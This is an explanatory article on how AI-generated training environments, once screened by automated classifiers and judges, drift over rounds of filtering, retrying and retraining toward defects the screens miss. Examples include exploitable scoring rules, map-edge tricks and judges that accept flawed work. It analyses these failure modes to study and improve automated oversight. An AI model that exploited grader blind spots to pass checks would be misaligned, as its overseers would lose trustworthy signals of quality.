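# How generators of training worlds learn the blind spots of the classifiers that screen them

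## How are generated worlds screened, and how does the screen's verdict reach the generator?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a scoring program grades the result, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The environment can be a video game, a copy of an office program, a computer terminal or a simulated kitchen. Engineers used to build most of these by hand. Since about 2025 many developers have had AI models build them, with a second automatic system to throw out the bad ones before any agent trains in them. The model that makes the environments can drift towards making bad ones that this system does not recognise.

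### Worlds that nobody looks at

A generated world is an environment, level, game or simulated video scene that a model, called the generator, produces for an agent to train in. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys text-based worlds and divides them by where the next state comes from. In some, a language model writes a program, and the running program is the world. In others, the model itself makes up what a computer would print in response to each command the agent types. Robotics relies heavily on the second kind. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes video generators that take a camera image and a planned movement and predict the frames that would follow. Many worlds also include a task and a scoring rule, and a mistake in either can ruin the world as thoroughly as a crash.

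Developers want thousands of these worlds, partly because the alternatives cost so much. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a single task. Of the generators described below, one produces a world for about four dollars and another for a few cents. Training on real systems has its own problems. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, point to the security risks of training an agent on live computers. World Labs, a company that builds simulated 3D scenes, notes in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) that failures come to light slowly on physical hardware. Larger training sets also help. When Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, trained the same computer-using agent on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 generated tasks, the largest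 set produced the best agent, with no sign of levelling off.

Their full collection holds 32,112 tasks. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take one person about 5,350 hours, or nearly three working years, and ten minutes is short for a task that takes an expert hours to write by hand. One founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling was the biggest bottleneck in the business.

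Skipping the check isn't very practical either. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) tested web environments taken directly from a language model and found a way to complete only 48.6% of the tasks within a limited number of steps. So developers automate the check. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which generates machine-learning research tasks, the check needs no human input, so the number of tasks grows with computing power rather than with the budget for reviewers.

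### What a screen gets wrong

A sound world is one that its designers would accept if they inspected it fully. A defective world is one they would reject, for example because the program crashes, a ball falls through a table, the scoring rule rewards the agent for doing nothing, or the content is something nobody wanted. Designers usually don't inspect worlds fully, so they rely on a screen, an automatic classifier, judge or check that accepts or rejects each world before training. The worlds it accepts are called survivors.

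Suppose a generator produces 1,000 worlds, 600 sound and 400 defective, and the screen rejects 360 of the defective ones and 30 of the sound ones. Its catch rate, the share of defective worlds it rejects, is 90%. It accepts 570 sound worlds and 40 defective ones, so its pass rate, the share of all worlds it accepts, is 61%. The 40 defective worlds it accepts are false passes, and the 30 sound worlds it rejects are false rejections. Its precision, the share of accepted worlds that are sound, is 570 out of 610, or about 93%. The developer can calculate the pass rate from the screen's verdicts alone, but the other numbers require finding out which worlds are really defective.

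It also matters how the 40 defective worlds got through. The screen may be slightly noisy, so that any defective world has a one-in-ten chance of passing. Or 35 of the 40 may be levels where the agent can win by walking off the edge of the map, which the screen never tests. In that case the screen has a blind spot, meaning it repeatedly accepts a recognisable kind of defective world. A generator can learn to make more worlds of that kind, but purely random errors give it no pattern to learn.

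ML-AutoResearch screens candidate tasks by testing whether each one runs from end to end and returns a finite score. The screen accepted 555 of 914 candidates. A task that runs perfectly but scores the wrong thing would pass, which is a possible blind spot.

Papers in this area use "false positive" in opposite senses. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang and colleagues use "false-positive rewards" to mean rewards given to bad work, because a positive verdict there means the work is good. In a paper that treats its screen as a defect detector, a positive verdict means the world is broken, so a false positive is a sound world that was thrown away. A low false-positive rate can therefore mean either that few bad worlds get in or that few good ones are lost. The terms "false pass" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

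### Filtering a batch once

How the screen's verdict is used determines how much the generator can pick up the screen's tendencies. In the loosest coupling, the verdict never reaches the generator. The generator makes a batch of worlds, the screen deletes the failures, and the agent trains on the rest.

*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) produces small text games in roughly this way, at an average of $4.12 each. A language model expands a theme into rules, and coding agents write the game, a level generator and a validator for the levels. The screen then applies three checks. First, a simple agent plays briefly, and the screen discards any game that crashes or hangs. Second, the validator checks sample levels to see, for instance, whether the goal is reachable. Third, two agents play the game, one running on a stronger language model than the other. If the weaker agent consistently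 earns more reward, the reward is probably close to random, and the screen discards the game. Of 100 themes, 65 yielded a game that passed all three checks.

The comparison is a good test for random rewards but a poor one for exploitable rewards. If a game rewards some trick, the stronger model will probably find it sooner and score higher, so the game will pass the check. The level checks have a different weakness. The coding agents that wrote the game also wrote the validator, so both can contain the same misreading of the rules. Agents playing the games occasionally score above 100% because the validator only estimates the best possible reward, which is a small sign of the validators' limits. Zhang and colleagues list imperfect reliability checking among the system's limitations.

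The 35 failures are discarded, and the generator model does not change. The coding agents get feedback only before the screen runs, when they test their own code, read the error messages and keep editing until the tests pass or a repair budget runs out.

### Regenerating until something passes

Many developers want to replace each rejected world, so they have the generator try again. If the screen gives a score rather than a yes or no, they can also draw N candidates and keep the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-N. Neither method changes the generator's weights, but both select worlds the screen favors, and the more candidates they go through, the more the screen shapes the output.

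Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, give their screen an unusually solid footing. They start from a mathematical problem, say how much stock to order each day, and solve it exactly with ordinary software. Only then does a language model dress the problem up as an interactive world with a story and at least ten tools. A candidate has to meet three criteria:

- The code and tools must run.
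- A fixed default strategy must earn an amount in a plausible range.
- The optimal strategy, replayed through the generated code, must earn what the solver computed beforehand.

When a world fails the screen, the generator makes another attempt. It needed 1.41 attempts per accepted world on average, and 65.6% of accepted worlds passed on the first attempt.

The reference answer for the third criterion comes from a solver, so a generator cannot pass it with persuasive text alone. However, the replay exists for only eight of the eleven problem families, and negotiation, one of the three families the agent trained on, is not among them. The replays also follow at most three fixed strategies, so they would miss a loophole that none of those strategies touches. None of the three criteria tests whether the story told to the agent describes the world accurately. In a small test on three families,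 the same screen did much more of the selecting for a weaker model, which took 2.50 attempts per delivered world, than for a stronger one, which took 1.03.

CUA-Gym sends back reasons along with the verdict. Each world is a desktop or web task with a starting state and a scoring script. One agent builds the starting state and a finished state in which the task is done. Another agent writes the scoring script without access to the first agent's code, because a single agent doing both jobs tends to write a script that re-checks its own construction steps. The pair moves on when five conditions hold:

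- The script that builds the starting state runs without error.
- So does the script that builds the finished state.
- The finished state scores exactly 1.
- The starting state scores exactly 0.
- The scoring script contains none of six forbidden patterns, such as paying out merely because a file exists.

If any condition fails, the building agent receives a report that names the condition and includes the scores and a recommendation, which is much more information than a bare rejection. The agent then tries again, for up to five rounds.

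The conditions test only the start and end of a task. Wang and colleagues know this and add a further filter after the loop. Several language models vote on each task, then a strong agent attempts it, and a program and a vision model score the result separately. The vote removed about 3,100 tasks and the trial runs removed another 1,278, some because they were trivially easy. The final set has 32,112 tasks, so roughly 36,500 had met all five conditions, and the later checks removed about 12% of them. Even the full screen looks only at the final state, so it cannot tell a clean edit from a destructive sequence that ends in the same state. The simulated websites also leave out logins, network delays and rare server failures.

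### Retraining on the survivors

The screen's verdict can reach the generator's weights through repeated fine-tuning. Developers sample worlds from the generator, screen them, fine-tune the generator on those that pass, and repeat the process with the new version. Features that the passing worlds share become more common in the next batch, including flaws the classifier misses.

A clear recent example comes from training a model to do mathematics. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), the model writes eight solutions to each problem, an acceptance rule picks the ones to train on, and the loop repeats. One illustrated solution reaches the correct answer, 45, even though one of its steps gives 9 × 5 as 50. A screen that compares only final answers accepts this solution, and the next version of the model trains on the bad arithmetic. A screen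 that recomputes every step rejects it. The equivalent among generated worlds is a game that launches but has a broken rule. At least one game generator has been retrained in such a loop, on the projects that launch.

*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which the generator's weights do not change but each accepted world becomes the starting point for the next. A defect that gets past the checks can therefore carry over into later worlds. During development, people reviewed the accepted worlds and turned every problem they found into a new checking rule, until they found no more. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on people examining worlds that had already passed.

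### Rewarding the generator for passing

The tightest coupling makes the screen's score the thing that the generator trains to raise. Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Canvas*, do this with a video model that simulates a two-armed robot, predicting both what the cameras see and what the fingertips feel. Three small classifiers, frozen so that their own weights no longer change, judge the generated footage:

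- The scene classifier compares a later frame with the opening one and scores whether the same objects and setting are still there.
- The touch classifier scores whether the predicted touch signals fit the picture.
- The state classifier scores whether the task looks complete.

The training procedure traces each score back through the classifier to find which changes to the video would have raised it, then adjusts the generator accordingly, without rejecting any videos. This gives the generator far more information than a yes or no would, because the feedback includes a direction of change for every frame.

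Xing and colleagues take two precautions against this. The state classifier's target is agreement with real footage of the same moment, so the generator gains nothing by showing success where the real robot failed. The original training loss, which ties the output to recorded video, also applies throughout training. Still, none of the three classifiers, as described, judges the motion between frames, so an object that jumps from one acceptable position to another could score well on all of them. The scene classifier learned partly from the generator's mistakes, but only those of an earlier version. The state classifier helps to train the simulator and later grades the robot's attempts inside it, so an error in the classifier would affect both steps.

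*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Ding, 2026) reports the same kind of coupling for text. A language model that simulates websites, terminals and other software goes through a final stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards from both written rubrics and fixed rules.

In the robot case, the rewarded generator seems to have made better worlds. Xing and colleagues ran the same robot controllers in the simulator and on real hardware across four tasks. Adding the state classifier raised the average correlation between simulated and real success rates from 0.602 to 0.885. A controller trained in the simulator tuned with all three classifiers succeeded on the real robot 70.8% of the time, against 67.5% for one trained in the simulator without them, although it did slightly worse on one of the four tasks. These comparisons were possible because the researchers had the real robot. A developer with thousands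 of generated worlds and no real system to compare them with sees only a rising pass rate, which could mean that the worlds are better or just that they are more likely to pass the screen.

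## What does filtering do to the defective worlds that remain?

The simplest case is a single batch, filtered once, from a generator that never changes.

### One batch, one screen

Suppose the generator makes 10,000 game levels. Of these, 9,000 are sound, and the screen accepts 80% of them. Another 900 are plainly defective because they crash or the player cannot reach the goal, and the screen accepts only 5% of them. The remaining 100 fall in the blind spot described earlier, where the agent wins by walking off the untested edge of the map, and the screen accepts 98% of them.

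| Kind of level | Made | Pass rate | Survivors | Share of batch | Share of survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 9,000 | 80% | 7,200 | 90% | 98.1% |
| Plainly defective | 900 | 5% | 45 | 9% | 0.6% |
| Blind spot (map edge) | 100 | 98% | 98 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 73.4% | 7,343 | 100% | 100% |

Filtering cuts the defective share of levels from 10% to 1.9% (143 of the 7,343 remaining levels), but it also changes the mix of defects. Edge levels made up a tenth of the defects before filtering and 69% after. Their share of all levels also rises, from 1.0% to 1.3%, so an agent training on the filtered set meets the edge trick slightly more often than it would have without the screen.

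The general formula is Bayes' rule. Multiply a kind's share of the batch by its pass rate, and the result is the fraction of the batch that both belongs to that kind and passes. Divide by the fraction of the batch that passes, and the result is that kind's share of the survivors:

share of survivors = share of batch × (pass rate of the kind ÷ pass rate of the batch)

Filtering raises the edge levels' share of the worlds from 1.0% to 1.0% × (98 ÷ 73.4), or 1.3%. A kind of world becomes more common whenever its pass rate is above the batch's, which is 73.4% here. So even a flaw that the screen catches a quarter of the time would become slightly more common.

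The same rule gives the defective share as a whole. If *d* is the defective share of the batch, *f* the pass rate of defective worlds and *p* the pass rate of sound ones, then

defective share of survivors = *d f* ÷ (*d f* + (1 − *d*) *p*)

In the example *d* is 10%, *f* is 14.3% and *p* is 80%. The formula shows that a screen's precision depends on what the generator sends it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, reports a language-model judge that passed 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Among the answers such a judge accepts, 4.3% are wrong if one in ten was wrong to begin with, and 29% are wrong if half were.

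A stricter screen can raise the defective share of the levels that remain. Suppose the developers tighten every threshold, so that plainly defective levels pass 1% of the time and sound ones 50%, but still don't test the map edge. The survivors are now 4,500 sound levels, 9 plainly defective ones and the same 98 edge levels. The defective share rises from 1.9% to 2.3%, because the stricter screen removes 2,700 more sound levels and only 36 more defective ones.

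If a screen's mistakes were random, every defective level would have the same chance of getting through. Suppose such a screen accepted the same 7,200 sound levels and the same number of defective ones, 143. About 14 of the 143 would be edge levels, and their share of all levels would fall from 1.0% to 0.2%. The pass rate, catch rate and precision would all match those of the screen with the blind spot, so a developer couldn't use them to distinguish the two screens.

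### How far one pass can shift the mix

One pass through a screen can make a world, or any kind of world, including the defective kind, at most 1/*Z* times as common as it was, where *Z* is the overall pass rate. Let *a*(*w*) be the probability that the generator makes a world *w*, and let *b*(*w*) be the probability that the screen accepts it. Among the survivors, *w* has probability *a*(*w*) *b*(*w*) ÷ *Z*, which is at most *a*(*w*) ÷ *Z* because *b*(*w*) is at most 1.

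The shift in the distribution as a whole has a similar limit. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the surviving worlds, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which filtering raised each world's probability. No factor exceeds 1/*Z*, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log(1/*Z*) nats. When the screen gives every world a definite yes or no, every survivor's factor is exactly 1/*Z* and the KL divergence equals this limit, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*.

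At the example's pass rate of 73%, no kind of world can become more than 1.36 times as common, and the distribution moves by at most 0.31 nats. The edge levels became 1.33 times as common, close to the maximum. These limits give little reassurance when few worlds pass. At a pass rate of 1%, they rise to 100 times and 4.6 nats, so a flaw that affects one world in a thousand could affect one in ten of the worlds that pass.

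Kim and colleagues also point out that a yes/no filter preserves the relative odds of the outputs it passes. If the generator makes one output a hundred times as often as another, and both pass, the first is still a hundred times as common among the survivors. They consider this an advantage because it leaves the model's knowledge undistorted, and they prove that no other way of enforcing the rule shifts the distribution less. For worlds it is also a drawback, because a sound level and an edge level that both pass keep the odds the generator gave them, and running the same test again will not separate them.

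All of this concerns a single pass. A generator retrained on its survivors starts the next pass from the shifted mix.

### Retrying until something passes

Retrying a single request until an attempt passes gives the same result as filtering a huge batch of attempts at that request, so the accepted world is just as likely to be defective whether it took one attempt or many. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) likewise argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that generating computer programs until one passes its tests cannot lower the chance that a passing program is wrong.

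The harm comes from the mix of requests. Suppose a generator receives 1,000 easy requests, for which 90% of its attempts are sound, and 1,000 hard ones, for which only 2% are. The screen accepts 80% of sound worlds and 5% of defective ones. With one attempt per request, 725 worlds pass for the easy requests and 65 for the hard ones. Of these 790 worlds, 54 (7%) are defective.

With unlimited retries, all 2,000 requests produce a world. The hard ones need about 15 attempts each on average, and three-quarters of them end with a defective world. Overall, 761 of the 2,000 worlds are defective, or 38%. The screen's error rates are the same as when filtering once, but filtering once dropped most of the hard requests and retrying put them back. Developers usually want hard worlds, so dropping them is also a drawback, but the retries mostly fill their places with defective worlds.

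In practice nobody knows in advance which requests are hard, though the number of attempts is a clue. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) formalize this for mathematics answers in *Mining or Synthesis?*. Their checker accepts every right answer and a fixed fraction ε of wrong ones. They assume that, before any attempts, the model's chance of solving a given problem is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They prove that if exactly one of *N* attempts passes, the expected probability that the accepted answer is wrong rises with *N*. Under these assumptions it equals ε*N* ÷ (1 + ε*N*). With ε at 10%, it is 17% after two attempts and 44% after eight, and it approaches 100% as *N* grows.

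Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed ε is a simplification, since a checker probably errs more on some problems than on others. So they also ran an experiment in which a language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote up to eight answers to each problem, and a program accepted those whose final result matched the reference. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get a mix of accepted and rejected answers, then drew 100 accepted answers from each group. Three mathematicians with PhDs checked these without knowing which group each came from, and failed any answer that was wrong or rested on unsound reasoning. Two language models judged 1,000 accepted answers from each group by the same standard.

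| Share of accepted answers judged wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The mathematicians' figures fit the proposition fairly well. With ε set to 0.19, the proposition gives 28% for two attempts, 36% to 43% for three or four, and 49% to 60% for five to eight. The match is loose because some problems in each group had more than one accepted answer. With only 100 answers per group, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% very probably is not. Only one mathematician read each answer, so it is unknown how often two of them would have disagreed.

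These percentages are for mathematics answers, so they don't measure how many generated worlds are defective. But a game that launches with a broken rule gets past its screen in the same way. In Shen and colleagues' system, the weaker model needed more than twice as many attempts per accepted world as the stronger one, so by the proposition its worlds deserve more suspicion. However, their exact solver should keep ε low for the defects that its test covers.

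In a second example, Stroebl and colleagues had models of different strength write at least 200 programs for each task in a standard coding benchmark. They screened the programs with the benchmark's original tests and used a much longer set of hidden tests to determine which were correct. The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs failed the longer tests. A strong model's first attempt could therefore be more reliable than a weak model's output after unlimited retries. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the screen. Even when computing was free, the best number of attempts was often under ten, and for a weak model with a high penalty it was zero. The wrong programs that passed were also worse in ways that no test measured, such as how well they followed the requested naming style.

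A developer who keeps the best-scoring candidate, with no minimum score, will use a bad one when all the candidates are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, raised the number of candidates from 1 to 32 in a test with film reviews, and the number of unacceptable outputs that got through more than doubled.

### Why a language model is a poor auditor of the survivors

An obvious, low-effort way to check a screen is to have a language model reread a sample of what passed, but the gap between the rows of the table shows that this can greatly underestimate the errors. Both judges found the upward trend, and each reported about twice as many wrong answers in the hardest group as in the easiest, but their error rates were far too low. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged about one accepted answer in eight to be wrong in the group where the mathematicians found one in two.

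*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, an earlier study by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), supports this. They had people check step by step through solutions that reached the right answer and mark the ones with broken reasoning. They then asked three language models to find the same flawed solutions. None did well, including GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. All of these judges are now old, and stronger ones would presumably do better.

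Not all automatic judges lean towards accepting. *Checking the Checkers* cites a specialised mathematics judge that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but also rejected 39.2% of right ones. By the formula above, a judge like that would cut a 10% defect rate to about 0.4%. But the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, and a generator's own mistakes may be harder to spot, especially those that have already passed a screen.

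### What filtering does to the sound survivors

A screen also changes which non-defective worlds the agent sees. In the running example, it rejected 1,800 non-defective levels and 857 defective ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections were mistakes. The distribution moved by 0.31 nats, and about 0.22 of that reflects which non-defective levels survived. If the screen rejects non-defective levels at random, the only loss is computing time, but if it rejects the unusual ones, the training set becomes less varied.

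The best evidence that this happens comes from image generators. OpenAI's CLIP model scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and researchers have often used it to screen generated images. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, tested how useful such images are as training data. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, scored each one against a phrase such as "a photo of [class name]", kept the top 30% of each class, and fine-tuned an image classifier on those. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same classifier on real photographs from the generator's training data, filtered by the same rule.

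On a test of telling aircraft models apart, the classifier started at 64.9% accuracy and reached 68.7% with 139,000 generated images, compared with 82.7% with the same number of real ones. The generated images that passed the filter had CLIP scores at least as high as those of the real images, so the scores did not reflect this gap. Three generated "flutes" that did not look like flutes scored between 0.263 and 0.285, when 0.249 was enough to put a real photograph in the top 30%. Generated pictures of an Airbus A320 often had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels. Stable Diffusion also uses a CLIP model to encode its prompts, so the generator and the filter were related, which may have helped its images score well.

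Geng and colleagues still found that filtering improved the results, but Liu, Liang and colleagues later found the opposite in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026). They trained a classifier on about a million real photographs plus three million generated ones from a single pool. Accuracy was 73.54% when they picked the generated images at random and 70.88% when they picked the ones with the highest CLIP scores.

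Their explanation is that CLIP favours typical images. They call a real image typical if it is the nearest neighbour of at least one other image in its class, and they put the rest in a more varied group. In a separate test on small photographs, generated images with high CLIP scores were closer to the typical group on three measures of similarity, but the differences were small (0.934 against 0.914 on one measure and 0.946 against 0.943 on another). Generated images tend to be typical anyway, so part of this tilt probably existed before filtering. The accuracy results are stronger evidence of harm, because both selections were the same size and came from the same pool.

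The two studies probably disagree because their generators differ. Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked from free-text prompts and often drew the wrong thing, so a filter had plenty of real errors to remove. The 2026 pool came from a newer generator trained directly on the classes in question. When a generator produces fewer defects, a larger share of the outputs a screen rejects are sound, and if those are the unusual ones, filtering can do more harm than good. Another of Liu and colleagues' experiments fits this account. Choosing images almost purely for their likeness to real ones worked best with the weakest of three generators, while the two better generators benefited from some weight on variety.

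## What changes when the generator is retrained on what passed?

Assume for now that retraining is perfect, so a generator fine-tuned on its survivors makes each world exactly as often as it occurred among them. Let *s*(*x*) be the chance that the screen accepts a world *x*, and let *pₜ*(*x*) be the chance that the generator makes it after *t* rounds of retraining. The rule for a single batch then applies again in every round:

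*pₜ₊₁*(*x*) = *pₜ*(*x*) *s*(*x*) ÷ *Zₜ*

*Zₜ* is the pass rate of that round's batch. Each round multiplies the probability of *x* by another factor of *s*(*x*), so after *t* rounds *pₜ*(*x*) is proportional to *p₀*(*x*) × *s*(*x*)ᵗ.

In the running example, the screen accepts 80% of sound levels, 5% of plainly defective ones and 98% of edge levels, which fall in its blind spot. Suppose retraining shifts the mix of the three kinds and the generator draws fresh levels within each kind, so the pass rates stay the same.

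| Rounds of retraining | Edge levels | All defective levels | Pass rate of the next batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 73.4% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.9% | 79.8% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 81.4% |
| 20 | 39.2% | 39.2% | 87.0% |
| 30 | 83.0% | 83.0% | 94.9% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes in the first round. The defective share reaches its minimum after two rounds, when the plainly defective levels have almost vanished, and the edge levels then push it up. After 12 rounds, the defective share is higher than before any screening. The pass rate rises throughout, and under perfect retraining it can never fall, because each round raises it by the variance of *s* across the batch divided by the batch's pass rate.

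### Edge levels have to beat sound levels

Each round multiplies the odds of an edge level against a sound one by 1.225, because the screen passes 98% of edge levels and 80% of sound ones. Worlds in a blind spot therefore become more common relative to sound worlds only if they pass more often. If the screen accepted 99% of sound levels, the edge levels' share of the output would slowly shrink, to 0.9% after 20 rounds, even though the screen still passed 98% of them.

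In a single batch, a kind of world becomes more common if it passes more often than average. That is harder to sustain in a retraining loop, because the average pass rate keeps rising. In the example, a flaw with a 75% pass rate would become slightly more common in the first round and less common in every round after that.

It also means that false rejections drive the drift as much as false passes do. The stricter screen described earlier accepts only 50% of sound levels and still misses the map edge, so the odds of an edge level nearly double each round. Edge levels make up more than half the output after seven rounds and 90% after ten.

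Automatic tests can easily reject many good worlds. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) describes simulated online shops that evolve through many versions, each checked with unit tests (small programs that each test one function). About 9% of the tests failed. Of the failures, 51% came from bugs in the tests, and only 10% affected how the shop's tools behaved. The researchers analysed the failures and removed only the shops with real tool defects before the next step. Dropping every shop with a failed test would have removed many working ones, probably starting with the complicated ones, where a test has more places to go wrong.

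The edge levels overtake the sound ones after 23 rounds if they start at one level in a hundred, and after 68 if they start at one in a million. Their initial rarity therefore gives limited protection, because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds against them.

The share of sound levels rises through round two and then falls because the covariance between soundness and *s*, a level's chance of passing the screen, changes sign. One round of perfect retraining changes the share by this covariance divided by the pass rate. The covariance starts positive because most defective levels crash and fail. Once those are gone, the remaining defective levels pass more often than the sound ones, so the covariance turns negative even though the screen hasn't changed.

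*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) proves a related result for a loop in which people choose which outputs to train on and some of those people choose maliciously. Average quality keeps rising if the malicious choosers' scores correlate positively with real preferences. If the correlation is negative, quality is no longer guaranteed to rise, and may oscillate or fall from its maximum.

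### When a world always gets the same verdict

The example's 98% chance applies to every new edge level. But many screens are programs that always return the same verdict on the same world, so *s*(*x*) is either 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a higher power changes nothing, so exact reweighting has no effect after the first round.

If the same 98 edge levels always passed and the other two always failed, a perfectly retrained generator would make no edge levels except those 98. Their share would then stay at 1.3% and the pass rate at 100%, so any further drift would need another cause.

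Noise in the verdicts is enough to cause drift. A language model acting as judge may accept a world on one reading and reject it on the next, so *s* falls between 0 and 1. Developers can reduce this noise by having the judge vote several times. *EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retrains a robot model on its own imagined footage and requires at least two yes votes out of three from the judge. A majority of three independent votes would turn an 80% pass rate into 90% and a 98% pass rate into 99.9%, which would roughly halve the speed of the drift in the running example. Voting would not slow the drift if sound worlds passed only half the time, because a majority of three leaves a 50% pass rate unchanged.

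Graded scores have a similar effect. If a developer keeps the top tenth of each batch, the cutoff score rises as the batches improve, so a level that passed in one round can fail in the next, and selection continues in every round.

The most important source is probably generalisation. A neural generator trained on 98 edge levels learns roughly what such levels look like, rather than memorising them, and makes similar new ones, some of which pass and some of which fail. This assumption is built into the running example, which draws fresh levels within each kind.

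*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that generalisation alone can keep the generator changing from one round of retraining to the next, even when the screen is a fixed yes/no rule. The generator is a linear formula fitted to data, with random noise around its predictions. The screen has its own, slightly wrong formula and accepts any point close enough to it. It rejects more points on the side of the generator's predictions farther from its own formula, so refitting moves the generator's formula towards the screen's. The refitted generator then scatters points around its new predictions, and the next screening removes those that fall outside the accepted band.

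If the number of accepted points grows without limit from round to round, the generator converges to the screen's formula instead of the true one. A stricter screen makes it converge faster, but to the same formula. When the screen's error is small, the early rounds can still help, because discarding outliers removes more noise than the screen adds bias.

Yi and colleagues also tested the loop on a small image generator first trained on 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a classifier picked the most realistic tenth of the generated images for the next round of training. They measured quality by FID, the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. With a classifier trained on 60,000 real digits, the generator reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker classifiers, the improvement stopped early or reversed.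 Yi and colleagues attribute part of the plateau to the classifier, which disproportionately rejected the digits that were harder to draw.

### Rewarding the pass rate directly

Some developers train the generator by reinforcement learning on the screen's verdict. *World Model Self-Distillation* (2026), for instance, rewards a video model with the one-word answer of a vision-language model asked whether a clip's quality and continuity are acceptable. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from a fixed starting generator. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, give the standard solution. The best generator makes each world with probability proportional to

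*p₀*(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*) ÷ β)

where *r*(*x*) is the reward. If the reward is the logarithm of *s*(*x*), this becomes *p₀*(*x*) × *s*(*x*) to the power 1/β, which is the retraining loop run for 1/β rounds. So β = 0.05 corresponds to 20 rounds, and because β can take any positive value, reward training is a continuous version of the loop.

Developers more often give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the average reward is *s*(*x*). The odds of the edge levels relative to the sound ones then rise by a factor of exp(0.18 ÷ β), and a β of about 0.044 brings their share to the same 39%. The exception for fixed verdicts still applies, because all the worlds that pass earn the same reward and keep their relative odds. Unlike filtering, which removes the worlds that fail, the penalty leaves some probability on them.

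The penalty's effect depends on which generator it uses as the reference. Shu and colleagues also consider the case where developers reset the reference to the current generator before each stage of training. The exponents then add, so ten stages at one value of β move the generator as far as a single stage at a tenth of that value. With these resets, the penalty slows each stage but doesn't limit the total drift.

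### Where the loop ends up

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves the main convergence results. In its model, the generator produces *K* candidates, a person picks one with probability proportional to exp(*r*), and the next generator trains only on the chosen candidates. When *K* is very large, the update is the equation at the start of this section with exp(*r*) in place of *s*.

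If the generator can represent any distribution and fits the selected outputs perfectly, and the reward has an upper limit, the average of exp(*r*) rises every round until it reaches its maximum, and the variance of exp(*r*) shrinks to zero. If the first generator gives some probability to the highest-scoring outputs, the loop converges to the first generator's distribution restricted to those outputs. In the running example, only edge levels would remain.

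Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with a generator of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images and retrained on 2,500 chosen using a classifier with 92% accuracy. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whatever class it chose. Although this reward did not target any class, the class proportions became steadily more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. No agent trained on these images, but the same mechanism makes edge levels multiply.

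The limit of repeated retraining depends only on which outputs score highest, however small their lead. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) extend the convergence result to people who differ in taste and choose inconsistently. They also prove that if some outputs score almost as high as the best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can produce a limit that has no overlap with the old one.

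In practice, a flaw with only a small advantage would spread slowly. Suppose levels with the flaw used to pass slightly less often than sound levels, but now pass 81% of the time against 80% for sound ones. The flawed levels would eventually take over, but if they started as one level in a hundred, they would need about 360 rounds to become as common as sound ones.

Both papers find that the loop is more stable when every round mixes in reference data, which can be real data or output from the first generator. Ferbach and colleagues show that the KL divergence from the reference stays bounded if the picked outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the training data, where *K* is the number of candidates per pick. Zhao and colleagues show that, under the same condition, the loop converges to a single distribution at a geometric rate. With four candidates per pick, the condition requires more than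 three-quarters of the training data to be reference data. When Ferbach and colleagues repeated the confidence experiment with two-thirds real images, the classes stayed roughly even and the reward still rose somewhat.

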